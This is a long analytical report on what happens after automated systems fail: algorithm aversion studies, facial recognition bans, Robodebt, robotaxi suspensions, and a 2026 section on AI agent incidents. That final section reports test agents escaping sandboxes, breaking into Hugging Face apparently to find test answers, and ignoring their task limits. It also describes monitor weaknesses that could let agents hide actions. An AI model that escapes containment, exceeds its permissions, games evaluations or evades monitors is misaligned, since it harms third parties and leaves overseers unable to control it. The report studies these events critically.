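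The people who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it, even when they had also watched the person do worse. This cost them money, because the human forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's in the business school task and 90 to 97 percent more in a task about airline passengers.

If one error is enough to make people abandon a system, nearly everyone will eventually have a reason to abandon even a good one. Suppose software gets 10 percent of cases wrong and staff get 15 percent wrong. After 20 cases, a supervisor has an 88 percent chance of having seen the software make at least one mistake. If every supervisor who saw one went back to using staff, the error rate on their cases would rise by half.

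Other experiments found the opposite preference. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had people estimate a quantity, gave them advice and let them revise their answer. People moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from other people. The two findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had mostly not seen the algorithm fail. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had not watched the model perform were also much more willing to rely on it.

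People's preference for AI also depends on the task. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, pooled 163 studies covering 93 kinds of decision. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than a person and saw no need for a decision tailored to the individual. Otherwise, they tended to prefer people. This suggests that a bank customer may trust software to detect fraud but want to discuss a missed mortgage payment with a person.

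The experiments are a poor guide to what organisations do, though. Dietvorst's participants bore the losses from their own choices and could switch freely. The officials running Robodebt saw it err thousands of times but kept it because other people bore the losses. Aversion probably matters most where the person who sees the error is also free to stop using the system, which fits Johnson and colleagues' finding that consumer products fell fastest.

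In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. An override would therefore help keep a system in use after it makes mistakes, as well as letting someone correct them.

### Bans and withdrawals that did not last

Redden and colleagues counted 13 American cities that had banned official use of face recognition software because of concerns about bias and inaccuracy. Police unions and conservative groups lobbied against such bans, according to Johnson and colleagues, and some of the bodies that had passed bans soon loosened them.

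Virginia barred local and campus police from using facial recognition from July 2021 unless the state legislature authorised it. The legislature did so a year later, requiring software that has found the right person at least 98 percent of the time in federal tests, with little variation between demographic groups. Police may not arrest someone on the basis of a match alone or use the software to track people in public in real time. The 98 percent standard covers only searches for people who are in the database, so it does not show how often the software will suggest an innocent person when the suspect is not there, an error that can lead to wrongful arrests.

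The New Orleans city council banned face recognition in December 2020. After murders rose sharply and the mayor and police asked for a change, it voted in July 2022 to let police request searches in investigations of violent crime. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that police had gone beyond these looser rules, with a private camera network sending officers live alerts when it recognised a wanted person. The police superintendent had suspended the automatic alerts in April.

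These bans were easy to undo because they left the technology intact. The policies that Johnson and colleagues identified all restricted the use of a system, not its development, so suppliers kept improving it and selling it elsewhere. PredPol, which sold software for predicting where crimes would happen, lost its contract with the Los Angeles police, renamed itself Geolitica and continued to serve other cities. SoundThinking, another police supplier, acquired some of its technology in 2023 and still maintains versions of it. A police force that gives up face recognition can resume it by renewing a subscription, whereas motorists who gave up leaded gasoline had cars that leaded fuel would damage.

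Australia stopped using income averaging but kept automated decision-making. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent law on automated decisions, a clear way for people to have them reviewed, publication of the rules and algorithms, and a body to audit them. Three years later, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the government had only just asked the Attorney-General to develop such a framework.

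In November 2025, the health department made an automated tool mandatory for deciding how much support older people receive. Human assessors collected the information but could not override the result, even when someone whose health had worsened was assigned less support. The department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill to let assessors use their judgement again, but the lower house had not yet approved it.

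Parliament has also considered letting computers make discretionary decisions in the national disability insurance scheme. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026), an article that opposes the change, reports in its headline that the bill passed in August. In September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to the bill tracker OPAX (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). Parliament had not yet voted on her bill.

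## Robotaxis after crashes and suspensions

A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries passengers. The operator usually owns all the cars, so it can withdraw them as quickly as an office can stop using software. But robotaxis fail in public and need permits, so a regulator can stop them too.

Three American operators have had to suspend some or all of their driving. Uber halted its tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a woman, resumed nine months later and sold its self-driving business in 2020. Cruise, which General Motors controlled, lost its driverless permits in California in 2023 and never carried public passengers again. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, took its cars off freeways twice in 2026 but kept driving on city streets.

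### Uber and the death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee at the wheel, who was there to take over if necessary, was watching a television show on a phone. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

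At about 43 miles an hour, the car covered more than 100 metres in those 5.6 seconds. Hard braking would have stopped it in under 30 metres. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking, and a few months earlier it had cut the crew from two people to one.

Uber immediately stopped testing in all four cities where it had cars. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test but did not suspend other companies, and in May Uber closed its Arizona operation. On 20 December it returned to public roads in Pittsburgh, with two employees in each car, a limit of 25 miles an hour and a short loop of streets. That same month Waymo opened a paid taxi service in the Phoenix suburbs, including Tempe, with safety drivers at first.

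The crash halted Uber's self-driving tests for nine months and closed its Arizona site, but it did not end the project. In April 2019, 13 months after Herzberg's death, investors put $1 billion into the self-driving unit at a value of $7.25 billion. In December 2020, Uber sold the unit to the start-up Aurora in a deal that valued the unit at about $4 billion, and invested $400 million in Aurora. By then the pandemic had reduced demand for Uber's ordinary rides, the company had promised investors a profit, and the unit was losing about $500 million a year. Cost explains the sale better than the crash does, although without the crash the unit might have been further along and worth more.

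Uber has since returned to robotaxis as a customer. Its app sends Waymo's cars to passengers in Austin and Atlanta, so Uber doesn't need its own fleet or engineers for the service and could leave again at little cost.

### Cruise: the crash, the concealment and the cost

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. California DMV (2021) announced deployment permits for Cruise and Waymo on 30 September 2021. Companies also need approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides. In August 2023, the commission let both companies do so throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet in the city.

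On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, but its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise employees met with the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, they showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video to officials, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety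 agency.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 of them to update their software. Its chief executive resigned, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff.

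The DMV knew about the collision on 3 October and let Cruise carry on for three weeks, so the crash as Cruise first presented it was not enough to prompt the suspension. But the dragging, which Cruise had left out, showed that the software could injure someone a second time after a collision, and a regulator might have suspended the permit for that alone. The length of the stop is better evidence that concealment mattered. Cruise changed the software within weeks, but it did not resume even supervised driving until the following spring, because it had to replace managers and regain officials' trust.

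Fines were a minor part of Cruise's costs. The company paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report, and $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission. It lost about $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, before the crash. GM accepted such losses because it hoped Cruise would bring in $50 billion a year in revenue by 2030.

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis on 10 December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion since 2016. It blamed the time and money still needed to expand and the growing competition. Both problems were partly results of the suspension, after which Cruise carried no passengers for more than 13 months while spending continued and Waymo grew. Alphabet was also losing heavily on Waymo, yet in July 2024 it promised another $5 billion. The comparison is limited because Alphabet is richer than GM, whose car business in China was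 doing badly. Still, the losses alone had not made GM leave before the suspension. The crash and its concealment probably made GM unwilling to keep accepting them. GM kept some of the engineers to work on driver assistance, and plans to start selling a car in 2028 that can drive itself on highways.

### Waymo's first freeway pause

Waymo began selling freeway rides around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, and later added Miami and Austin. Police1 describes one new route that runs 45 miles down US 101 from near San Francisco's City Hall to San Jose's airport.

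In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. According to the report, the software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post by a passenger whose car went through cones and sped away from police, which the passenger called "the freakiest experience I've ever had".

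Waymo stopped freeway driving on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It owns all of them and carried out the recall by sending them new software between 16 and 29 June, without bringing them into a garage. The update was meant to help the cars recognise roadworks better, prioritise them over other hazards and slow down inside them. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had strayed into a closure.

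According to the filing, Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, but riders returned only about a month later, after a ten-week pause. Waymo presumably drove without the public in between. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the riders' return on 29 July.

### The second pause and California's ban

The repair did not prevent further closed-lane incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the next recall filing, reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it.

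The spring filing lists 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the autumn one lists 11 in 40 days. These similar counts are only weak evidence that the new software achieved little, because Waymo has not published its freeway mileage and restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. The incidents also come in clusters, since one badly marked closure can mislead every car that passes. A better measure would be the share of closures that the cars handled correctly.

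On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California's freeways. A DMV spokesperson quoted in ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in Arizona, Texas and Florida the same day, although the DMV has no authority there. Cruise had responded similarly in 2023. One state's regulator can therefore lead a company to suspend service nationwide, because continuing elsewhere would risk the same fault appearing there.

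Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy so far was to keep the vehicles off freeways. The other concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, this second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had completed the update for it on 6 November. At the end of the month the freeway ban was still in force, and the DMV had set no date for lifting it.

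City service continued throughout both pauses:

| | Fleet | US markets | Rides a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, freeway rides begin | about 2,500 | 5 | about 230,000 in California alone |
| June and July 2026, first recall and return | 3,871 able to use freeways | 11 | over 500,000 |
| November 2026, ban and second recall | 4,488 | 13 or 15 | over 500,000 |

The California figure is converted from the million rides a month that Waymo claimed in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The count of 11 markets comes from KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). For November 2026, KGTV's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) gives 13 markets, and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives 15.

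The fleet grew by at most 16 percent between the two freeway recalls, and probably by less, because the June figure left out cars that could not drive themselves on freeways. The figure "over 500,000" is too imprecise to show whether riders left, since it would still be true after a fall from 560,000 to 510,000.

### Why California restricted a type of road

The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways by modifying the company's deployment permit instead of suspending it. A deployment permit approves a company's technology for stated conditions, known as the operational design domain, which can include areas, types of road, speeds and weather. The DMV can remove one condition and leave the rest. To end the restriction, Potter reports, Waymo must show that its driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo can collect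 this evidence by testing on freeways with a trained employee at the wheel, which is still allowed.

The incidents that prompted the ban all happened on freeways, where a crash is likely to be worse. A car at 65 miles an hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25. Waymo could also keep most of its business, since it offered freeway rides in only five markets. Regulators could not have limited a ban on the Boeing 737 MAX in this way, because its fault could appear on any flight.

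Banning robotaxis from freeways may not address the underlying fault, however. Roadworks, police officers waving traffic through and school buses with flashing lights all require a car to set aside the usual rules of a road it has already mapped, and all of them occur on city streets. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymos that stopped for a school bus and then set off again before its lights had gone out. Waymo changed the software, but most of the violations that NHTSA is now investigating happened after the change. If the weakness is general, a freeway ban keeps the cars out of the most dangerous places but does not fix it.

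Some people want a wider suspension. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that the Teamsters union in California has called for the state to revoke Waymo's licence. The union represents drivers whose jobs robotaxis threaten, so safety is not its only interest, but that does not make it wrong about the school buses.

Waymo also limits the conditions in which its cars drive. After one of them drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, the company restricted driving in bad weather and changed its maps before it had a permanent repair, according to NHTSA's recall acknowledgement. Such limits are quick to impose and don't require a working software fix. They are also easy to lift, perhaps too easy. In July Waymo itself judged its cars ready for freeways, and by October they were entering closed lanes again.

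California had made such partial restrictions easier to impose several months before the ban. Under rules announced in April 2026, emergency officials can order a company to keep its driverless cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to clear it, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The state may restrict or suspend the permit of a company that doesn't comply. The industry's trade association welcomed the rules as a workable path to deployment, which suggests that companies prefer limited penalties with known conditions to the full suspension that Cruise received.

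### Safety records

Waymo says that over 270 million driverless miles to June 2026 its cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes that caused injury than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. Each figure is

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes ÷ crashes expected of human drivers over the same miles).

Waymo itself estimates the expected number, so a sceptic will question it first. But even if the estimate were twice what it should be, the reductions would fall from 82 to 64 percent and from 95 to 90 percent, and the cars would still be much safer than human drivers. A 2024 analysis by the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering about 25 million miles, found 88 percent fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injury. It used a different source of data, but Waymo helped to write it.

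Deaths are still too rare to compare robotaxis with human drivers. American drivers are involved in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles of average human driving would typically result in about three deaths, but the actual number could be one or six by chance alone.

In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so miles from earlier years were driven by a product that no longer exists. Reimer also thinks that being somewhat better than human drivers will not satisfy the public, and that robotaxis will have to be orders of magnitude safer if they are to spread.

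Waymo's figures and the DMV's reason for the ban can both be right. A low average over hundreds of millions of miles, most of them probably on city streets, is very weak evidence about the risk in a freeway lane full of workers. Waymo emphasises that the 24 incursions in the two filings caused no collisions. But if each incursion had carried a one-in-twenty chance of hitting someone, there would still have been a 29 percent chance that all 24 ended harmlessly. The lack of collisions therefore rules out only a very high risk per incursion, and one collision could kill several people.

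Six months before one of its cars dragged a woman in San Francisco, Cruise also claimed a strong safety record, with 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles. That record covered far fewer miles than Waymo's, and it did not help Cruise once officials thought the company was hiding information from them.

### Whether rivals gained

Waymo gained most from Cruise's exit. In March 2024, with Cruise still suspended, the Public Utilities Commission let Waymo expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula. Regulators had not judged all driverless cars by Cruise's failure. Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to over 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, though some of that growth would have happened without Cruise's exit.

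In California, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and only six have received permits to test without one, according to a State Assembly analysis. Accidents probably don't explain most of the decline, since companies also merged or ran out of money. Waymo is the only robotaxi company with a deployment permit in the state.

Waymo's freeway ban gave its rivals little chance to win customers in California, because no other company could legally sell driverless rides there. Passengers who needed a freeway presumably went back to human drivers. Tesla, Zoox and Motional are expanding in other cities, as they were before November. Waymo has kept growing too. In August 2026, between its two freeway pauses, the CPUC approved Waymo's passenger safety plan for a larger service area that includes San Diego and Sacramento (CPUC, 2026). After the ban, Waymo opened its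 service to teenagers in six more cities outside California.

Baidu's robotaxi service in China, Apollo Go, had an accident that closely resembled Waymo's trouble with roadworks. In August 2025 one of its cars fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger on board, who was unhurt. Apollo Go provided 2.2 million fully driverless rides from April to June that year and 3.1 million from July to September, so the accident did not visibly slow its growth.

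## AI agents that acted beyond their instructions in 2026

California could keep Waymo off its freeways because the state issues the permits and each car is in one place, but an AI agent can act on any computer it finds a way into. In July 2026, agents being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another company's computers. By the end of the year, more incidents had come to light, and both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had temporarily stopped some of their work.

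Discontinuance happens only when customers stop using agents they already had. Customers may notice nothing when a developer pauses training of its next model, and they keep the previous product when it withholds a finished one. Press reports often describe all three as one retreat from AI.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents were being tested on how well they could find and exploit weaknesses in software when they escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The investigators think the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The only customer content the agents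 opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with such tests.

About 700 agents allegedly took part in the intrusion, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. OpenAI later said the main model involved was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

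The intrusion did little damage, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took it as a reason to slow the whole industry down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a more capable group of agents, equally willing to ignore its instructions, could have caused a catastrophe, and that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. The intrusion is good evidence that the agents were willing to ignore their instructions, since hundreds of them attacked a target that nobody had given them, but the six to 12 months is Amodei's own forecast.

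### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then restored these abilities with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Smaller training runs and work on customers' products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which will continue after the pause and which it estimated would add roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the work it monitors.

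OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, when it announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It released the model two days later, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Customers had a more capable agent within a week of the largest run restarting.

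OpenAI justified the release partly with a test, modelled on the July intrusion, that let agents attack the systems around them instead of doing the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. The result shows that OpenAI had reduced a known failure, but it is weaker evidence about failures nobody had yet seen, and it applies only to Astra.

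On 20 September an agent based on another internal model escaped its sandbox during training and reached an outside chatbot. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's monitors noticed within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before people stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and internal use of its most capable models.

Reports disagree about when and why OpenAI paused training. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* says OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that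 it resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which means the pause began on 20 September. NDTV's date is probably a misprint, and the agents' behaviour on government websites could have prompted the announcement but not the pause.

The restart date of 1 October comes from OpenAI, which did not publish it until 23 October. For three weeks, readers of the September announcement could have believed that training was still stopped. OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It set this condition itself and judged whether it had been met. By contrast, after grounding the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA published the changes it required and decided when Boeing had made them.

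During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and barred its most advanced training from the internet. It said it had found no easy way for agents to escape while hiding from its monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found a weakness in the monitoring earlier in the year that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

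### A withheld model and a delayed one

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the tasks it was given, although OpenAI had called the previous model its best-behaved yet. Customers missed an upgrade but kept the tools they were using, and they could look to other companies for an upgrade. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days before the report, and it released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

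On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay. But a failure at another company had contributed to it, since in September he had named the Hugging Face intrusion as one of two reasons to slow down. The other was that AI was speeding up its own development.

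Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. It also notes that Anthropic had told investors in a filing on 26 October about a delay of "more than a month". The filing makes the delay more credible, because a company can be sued for a false statement to investors. It also means that Anthropic decided on the delay at least five weeks before the essay that made headlines.

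| Developer | What it held back | Kind of stop | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An earlier Mythos model | Product | February to June |
| OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Training | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Training | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Product | No new date announced when shelved |
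| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Training | November to January or later |

### Whether customers cut back

Customers who rent software by the month can leave quickly, but most had no direct reason to do so after July. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of a test, and Hugging Face had not hired them. Like the officials who ran Robodebt, customers whose own agents work well are not the ones harmed by the errors.

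Some organisations were spending more because of AI. Bank of America said in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had exposed. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The rise suggests that companies were using AI to look for flaws on a large scale, but it isn't evidence about agents in customer service or accounting.

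Investors did not expect a retreat either. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and the shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. That rise is poor evidence of approval, because index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close. Subscription revenue and counts of active users measure use better than share prices do, but like the online banking totals, they would not show how many people had quit. The surveys that found more firms adopting AI and agents came out in August, too early to show whether firms dropped their agents after the autumn's incidents.

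### California's lawsuit and the outside assessors

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his claim that the company's careless testing is a public nuisance and violates the state's unfair competition law. He alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control but had told his office about more than 80, including incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and the figure is not a count of successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

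The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than Cruise paid federal regulators for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. A different count could produce a much larger sum. The other remedies matter more. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices.

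On the same day OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended.
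- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the 12 September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access for outside evaluators. Apollo's team of six will instead stay for four months and Transluce's for six weeks, and the assessors cannot read the staff's internal messages. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, even though the public knows the length and terms of OpenAI's pauses only from OpenAI.

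### The November outages

Between 12 and 17 November, Microsoft's email service failed, the FAA halted flights across the United States, and JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble accessing their money. Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency's classified internal network also had outages. Some people immediately suspected AI agents. On 17 November, Fortune ran a headline claiming that the White House was starting to admit that "rogue AI" was attacking bank accounts and airline tickets.

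Officials gave a different account. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said there had been no cyberattack and that companies and agencies had been patching and upgrading old systems. Bank executives and the NSA reportedly told members of Congress that AI models had found many flaws in their software and that the rush to repair them had overwhelmed their systems. Stanciuc had not verified that report, which rests on three unnamed sources. But Forlini (2026) reports in *AI is driving a wave of system patches* that a spokesperson for Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also blamed botched patches for the bank and NSA outages.

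The public explanations are consistent with this account but do not confirm it. Chase blamed a software bug, Apple blamed an internal update, and the NSA blamed routine maintenance. The grounding of flights fits the account least well. According to the Los Angeles Times article *‘It’s not fine’*, the transport secretary said that the FAA's new AI tool had played no role, but four days after the failure he still could not name the cause.

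One technology executive told the newspaper that so many failures in so short a time were too improbable to be coincidence. If outages on this scale normally happened once a week on average, six or more would occur by chance in about one week in 1,700. But a rush of patches raises the risk everywhere at once. If it tripled the usual rate, six or more would occur in about one week in 12, without any attacker or any single faulty product. The cluster is good evidence of a shared cause, which could be the pressure to patch quickly.

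Even if the official account is right, it does not settle who was to blame, because the AI tools found real flaws, staff approved the repairs, and managers left too little time to test them. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that a tool may not know what else a repair will break, and that the person approving it sees the recommendation but not the systems it touches. In the 737 MAX case, by contrast, investigators could identify one piece of software for regulators to order Boeing to change. Banning AI searches for flaws would leave the flaws in place for attackers, who have similar tools. The FBI warned in November that criminals had been using an AI agent platform to break into organisations since at least August.

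### Whether failures could halt the spread of agents

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that competition makes it hard to withdraw from AI. Companies and governments that keep people in charge lose ground to those that hand more decisions to machines, so each has a reason to continue even if all would prefer to stop. The banks' position in November fits this argument, since a bank that gave up AI searches would still face attackers who used them.

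The developers' behaviour fits this account less well. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped despite competition, though competition may have limited how long they stopped. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the training pauses lasted from 11 days to more than six weeks. Anthropic held Mythos back for longer and, by Amodei's estimate, lost much of its lead as a result. He also thinks that competition can reward caution, because talented recruits prefer careful companies and rivals then copy them. Kulveit and co-authors describe a process that would take years and reach far beyond AI companies, so five months of incidents can neither confirm nor refute it.

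Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect high-stakes uses of AI to spread slowly even without visible failures, because organisations need time to change their procedures and safety rules slow adoption. A visible failure would then have less adoption to halt. The outages partly support this view, since the tools found flaws faster than the banks' staff could test repairs. Waymo's slow and interrupted progress onto freeways is similar. But Hugging Face had adopted nothing, and caution among users does not protect a company from a developer's test agents, or from attackers who adopt agents quickly because no safety rule restrains them.

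In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He instead wants Congress to pass a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. The law would also block the training or release of models above certain capability levels until their safeguards had improved. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that developers would have to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

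The year's events support his argument that voluntary restraint is not enough. OpenAI has committed to slowing or stopping whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, and it paused twice. But it alone decided when the danger had passed, announced one restart three weeks late, and gave its assessors less access than Altman had promised. Legal limits on leaded gasoline likewise lasted longer than Ethyl's voluntary suspension of sales.

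A law might also suit Anthropic. Critics accuse the company of trying to write rules that would hold back its competitors, although Amodei's proposals would also bind Anthropic and leave it liable for harm. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects instead that Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, how he would find out that it could not, or whether he would accept a pause that included China. Even if Congress passed everything Amodei proposes, the law would slow the arrival of stronger agents, but customers could keep using the ones they have.

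Congress would also need a president willing to sign such a law. The Associated Press reported that Donald Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI. That day he and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors. During the November outages Trump told reporters, "It's fine." A ruling for California could compel OpenAI to do what the accord leaves optional, but Bonta has asked the court to change how the company develops and tests its agents, not to stop anyone from using them.
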